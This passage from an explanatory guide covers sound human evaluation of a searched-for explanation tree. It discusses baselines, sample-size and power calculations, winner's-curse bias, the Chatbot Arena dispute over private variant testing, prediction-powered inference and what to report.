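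| Best of a random selection | spend as many human answers as the search did on random trees, and take the one with the best average | the predictor and query rule were worth having |
| Starting point | take the tree the club was already using, or the one the search began with | the search improved on what the club had |

The starting point is usually the easiest to beat, so beating it alone is weak evidence. The proxy can be much harder to beat. In Lage and colleagues' mushroom run, the search only matched the trees chosen by proxy, and in Nadizar and colleagues' experiment it did worse than the proxy. The club should name its proxy before the search, so that it can't pick a weak one afterwards.

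Comparing the search with random selection takes the most work because it doubles the human effort. Lage and colleagues made this comparison only in simulation. An easier option is to compare the chosen tree with the best of the varied trees that members judged at the start of the search, before the predictor had any influence. That tree was picked using fewer judgements than the full search, which the club should mention when it reports a win.

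### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose each new judge compares the winner with one rival and picks the easier tree. If people have no preference, the winner should get about half the votes. A two-sided 5% test means that the club will wrongly announce a difference, in either direction, 5% of the time when there is none. A power of 80% means that it will detect a real preference of a given size four times out of five. If a share p of all possible judges prefer the winner, the number of judgements needed is approximately:

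n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The required number rises steeply as the preference gets weaker:

| True preference for the winner | Independent judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20 |
| 75% | 29 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

A test with ten new judges who each make one choice could reliably detect only a preference above 90%. With 47 judges and a true preference of 60%, the test would find a significant difference only about 27% of the time, so a non-significant result doesn't show that two trees are equally good.

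Some judges will answer "equal". If a fifth do and the club leaves those answers out of the test, it needs 59 judges to get 47 choices. It should still report how many judges saw no difference.

Testing against three rivals also raises the risk of at least one false alarm, to 14% if the tests are independent and each uses a 5% threshold. The club can either choose one main comparison in advance or use a stricter threshold of about 1.7% (5% / 3) for each test. With the stricter threshold, detecting a 70% preference takes 63 judgements instead of 47. The same 63 people can make all three comparisons, because each person gives only one answer per comparison.

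Asking fewer people more often is not a substitute, because one person's answers are not independent. Even if each member judges explanations of many different mushrooms, someone who likes short explanations will tend to prefer them every time. If each person gives m answers, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ, then:

equivalent independent answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

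Suppose ten members give 20 answers each and ρ is 0.2. Their 200 answers are worth 200 / 4.8, or about 42 independent ones, which is too few to detect even a 70% preference reliably. However many questions the ten members answer, their answers can never be worth more than 10 / 0.2 = 50 independent ones. To detect a 60% preference, the club could ask 70 people for five answers each. The same problem arises with mushrooms. If everyone judges explanations of the same three mushrooms, the result may not hold for a fourth.

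### Why the winning score is not the result

The score that made the tree win can't replace this test, because choosing the highest score also selects for luck. The highest prediction is usually too high for the same reason.

Suppose 25 judges compare each of 27 trees with the same rival, and each tree's true share of preferences is 50%. Each measured share then has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent results is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true value, so the winning tree will appear to be preferred by about 70% of judges. This result would often be significant in an ordinary test that ignored the other 26 trees. When new people judge the winning tree, its expected share is 50%.

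Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measured this effect on 14 benchmarks for AI models in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). They ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks, scored them again on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The top model's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points.

They also tested a correction for cases where no new data are available:

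1. Draw a random sample of the tasks, smaller than the full set, and rank the models on it.
2. Measure how far the sample's winner scores above its own result on the full set.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the excess.
4. Multiply by √(tasks in the sample / tasks in the full set), because a smaller sample contains more luck.

This reduced the average error in the split test to 0.73 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, it lowered the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. That 0.9-point correction is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. The analysis placed 13 of the 173 models in a leading group whose order the data couldn't determine.

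Collecting new judgements is safer than relying on this correction. The club could apply the correction to a final shortlist if the same members had judged every tree on it, but it doesn't suit the whole search, because it assumes a fixed set of candidates that all face the same tasks. *Valuing Winners* (2026) also found in simulations that such corrections can overshoot when samples are small and candidates are nearly tied, which is when luck matters most.

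### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors compare responses from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores, and AI companies follow the ranking closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that some companies privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best result.

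For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous chatbots which company had made them. The researchers identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. According to the paper's conference abstract, the model Meta released after those 27 tests took second place.

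As a test, they also submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it supports the researchers' argument. If the scores differ only by noise, a company that publishes the higher one is choosing the luckier result, and a confidence interval for a single score doesn't account for that choice.

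The two sides are fairly close on how much picking the highest-scoring variant inflates its score. Singh and colleagues put the standard error of a score at 347.4 / √votes, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. With that error, the best of 27 identical variants would look about 13 points better than it is. For 50 identical variants, the researchers' formula for the inflation gives an upper limit of 17.7 points, and Arena's simulation gives about 11. The exact average for normally distributed errors is about 14.

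The paper and the platform disagree mainly about a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by far more; the paper mentions both 50 and 100 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the platform objected that the simulated variants differed in true quality, so much of the gain came from finding a better model, which is what a benchmark is for. The objection is sound. Suppose 27 variants receive 3,000 votes each, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The winner's score will be about 42 points above the average variant's, with about 38 of those points due to its higher true score and only 4 due to luck.

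A real gain in votes can still be a poor guide to general quality. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was customised to optimise for human preference. The Decoder reports that the version without this customisation did significantly worse. As with OpenAI's April 2025 update, a larger sample of votes would not have revealed the problem. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and Arena is defending its own product.

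Arena rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test several variants. But it did change how it labels results. In May 2025 the site, then called LMArena, published its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025). If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the site would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025 the site extended a similar label, "preliminary", to every model tested anonymously before release.

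If the old votes stay in the calculation, new votes remove the bias only gradually. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, a 13-point bias would shrink to about 8. Counting only votes from after the release would remove it at once. Arena can recalculate scores this way, as it did in July 2026 when it updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to include only votes from 1 July onwards.

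Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) added a requirement for models that appear on the leaderboard just before their release. The company must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. But the latest policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test multiple variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time. Without the full record, a reader can't tell how many variants a company tested to get a score.

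Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden attempts there could have been before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. Similar variants tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so one is less likely to lead by luck than if the variants were independent. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants require the same margin as 5 to 19 independent ones. Yang and Chen also checked 394 leads of one entry over the next on another leaderboard, and only three passed an ordinary significance test, even with no allowance for hidden attempts.

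### Getting more from a small test

Some searches produce a prompt instead of a single tree. Suppose the club uses its winning prompt to generate explanations for 10,000 mushroom photographs and wants to know what share of the explanations people would find clear. Members can label only 100 explanations, with 1 for clear and 0 for unclear. The predictor can score all 10,000, but its average score may differ from the true share.

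Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

estimate = average prediction over all cases + average of (human score − prediction) over the labelled cases

Suppose the predictions average 0.62 over the 10,000 explanations. On the 100 labelled explanations, people's scores average 0.55 and the predictions average 0.63, so the predictions are 0.08 too high on average. The corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54.

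The uncertainty comes from both averages. If N is the number of predictions and n the number of human labels, then:

standard error = √(variance of predictions / N + variance of gaps / n)

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.5 for the human scores, 0.4 for the predictions and 0.3 for the gap between them. The 100 labels alone would give a standard error of 0.5 / √100 = 0.050. Adding the predictions reduces it to √(0.4² / 10,000 + 0.3² / 100), or about 0.030. Reaching 0.030 without the predictions would take about 270 labels. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from measuring the gap on only 100 explanations, so scoring a million explanations instead of 10,000 would barely help.

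The saving depends on how well the predictions follow the human scores from case to case. Their correlation in this example is 0.8. If it were 0.3, the gaps would have a standard deviation of 0.54, and the method would give a standard error of 0.054, worse than ignoring the predictor. A refinement called PPI++, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes, prevents this by adjusting how much the predictions count. With the best weight and very many predictions, 100 labels are worth:

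100 / (1 − correlation²)

That is about 110 labels for a correlation of 0.3, 133 for 0.5, 278 for 0.8 and 526 for 0.9.

Real AI judges may be nearer the bottom of that range, at least when people compare good chatbots. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applied the method to about 55,000 human comparisons, and GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of them. If people and the AI judge each favour the two sides equally often, with no ties, 68% agreement means a correlation of about 0.37. At that correlation, adding the AI's labels to 100 human labels gives the precision of about 116 human labels alone. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict where the AI judge and people would agree, and used it to filter the AI's labels. The club should measure the correlation in a small pilot before relying on a smaller test.

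The human labels must be a random sample of the cases, because the correction assumes that the gap on the labelled cases is typical of all 10,000. If members labelled only the 100 cases the predictor scored highest, and those scores were too high by, say, 0.25, the estimate would fall to 0.37 instead of 0.54. If a program chose the cases with known, unequal probabilities, the club can reweight them, as with any actively chosen sample. Most work on evaluating AI systems in this way assumes that earlier answers don't influence which cases people see next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends the method to rankings in which they do.

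The predictor also must not have learned from the 100 labels. If it had, it would fit them unusually well, and both the correction and the standard error would be too small. The method estimates what people would say, so it keeps any errors they share.

### What to report

Published studies often leave out facts that readers need to assess their human evaluations. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined how papers at computational linguistics conferences evaluate long texts written by AI. Among papers that reported the number of human judges, the median was three. However, 23% of papers didn't report this number, and 15% didn't report how many texts people judged. Only 9% reported statistical measures, and none used a power calculation to choose the sample size.

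Some researchers fill in a standard form about their human evaluation, which can show readers how weak a test is. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of legal language, the form reports five judges and a power of 0.33, so the test would miss a real difference of the assumed size two times out of three. But the form doesn't always provide this information. In *QFrBLiMP* (2025), which has 12 judges, it gives the power as "X", apparently a placeholder that nobody replaced.

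The club's report could contain these entries, here with invented results:

| What to disclose | The club's entry |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 500 trees, of which members judged 40; one earlier search, abandoned after two rounds |
| Search judges | 10 members, unpaid, 100 answers in total |
| Test judges | 63 people from other clubs, with no part in the search; 4 more excluded under rules set in advance |
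| Question | the exact wording, instructions and layout |
| Method | the description of the trees, the predictor, the query rule and the reason for stopping |
| Rivals | the smallest accurate tree, the best of a random selection with 100 answers, and the club's old tree |
| Planned size | enough to detect a 70% preference with 80% power, allowing for three tests |
| Results | preferred by 71% to the old tree, 62% to the random choice and 51% to the smallest tree, each with its confidence interval and the number of "equal" answers |
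| Winning score | given only as the reason the search chose this tree |
| Use of the test | once, after the search had ended |
| Data | every judgement, with names removed, including those about trees that lost |
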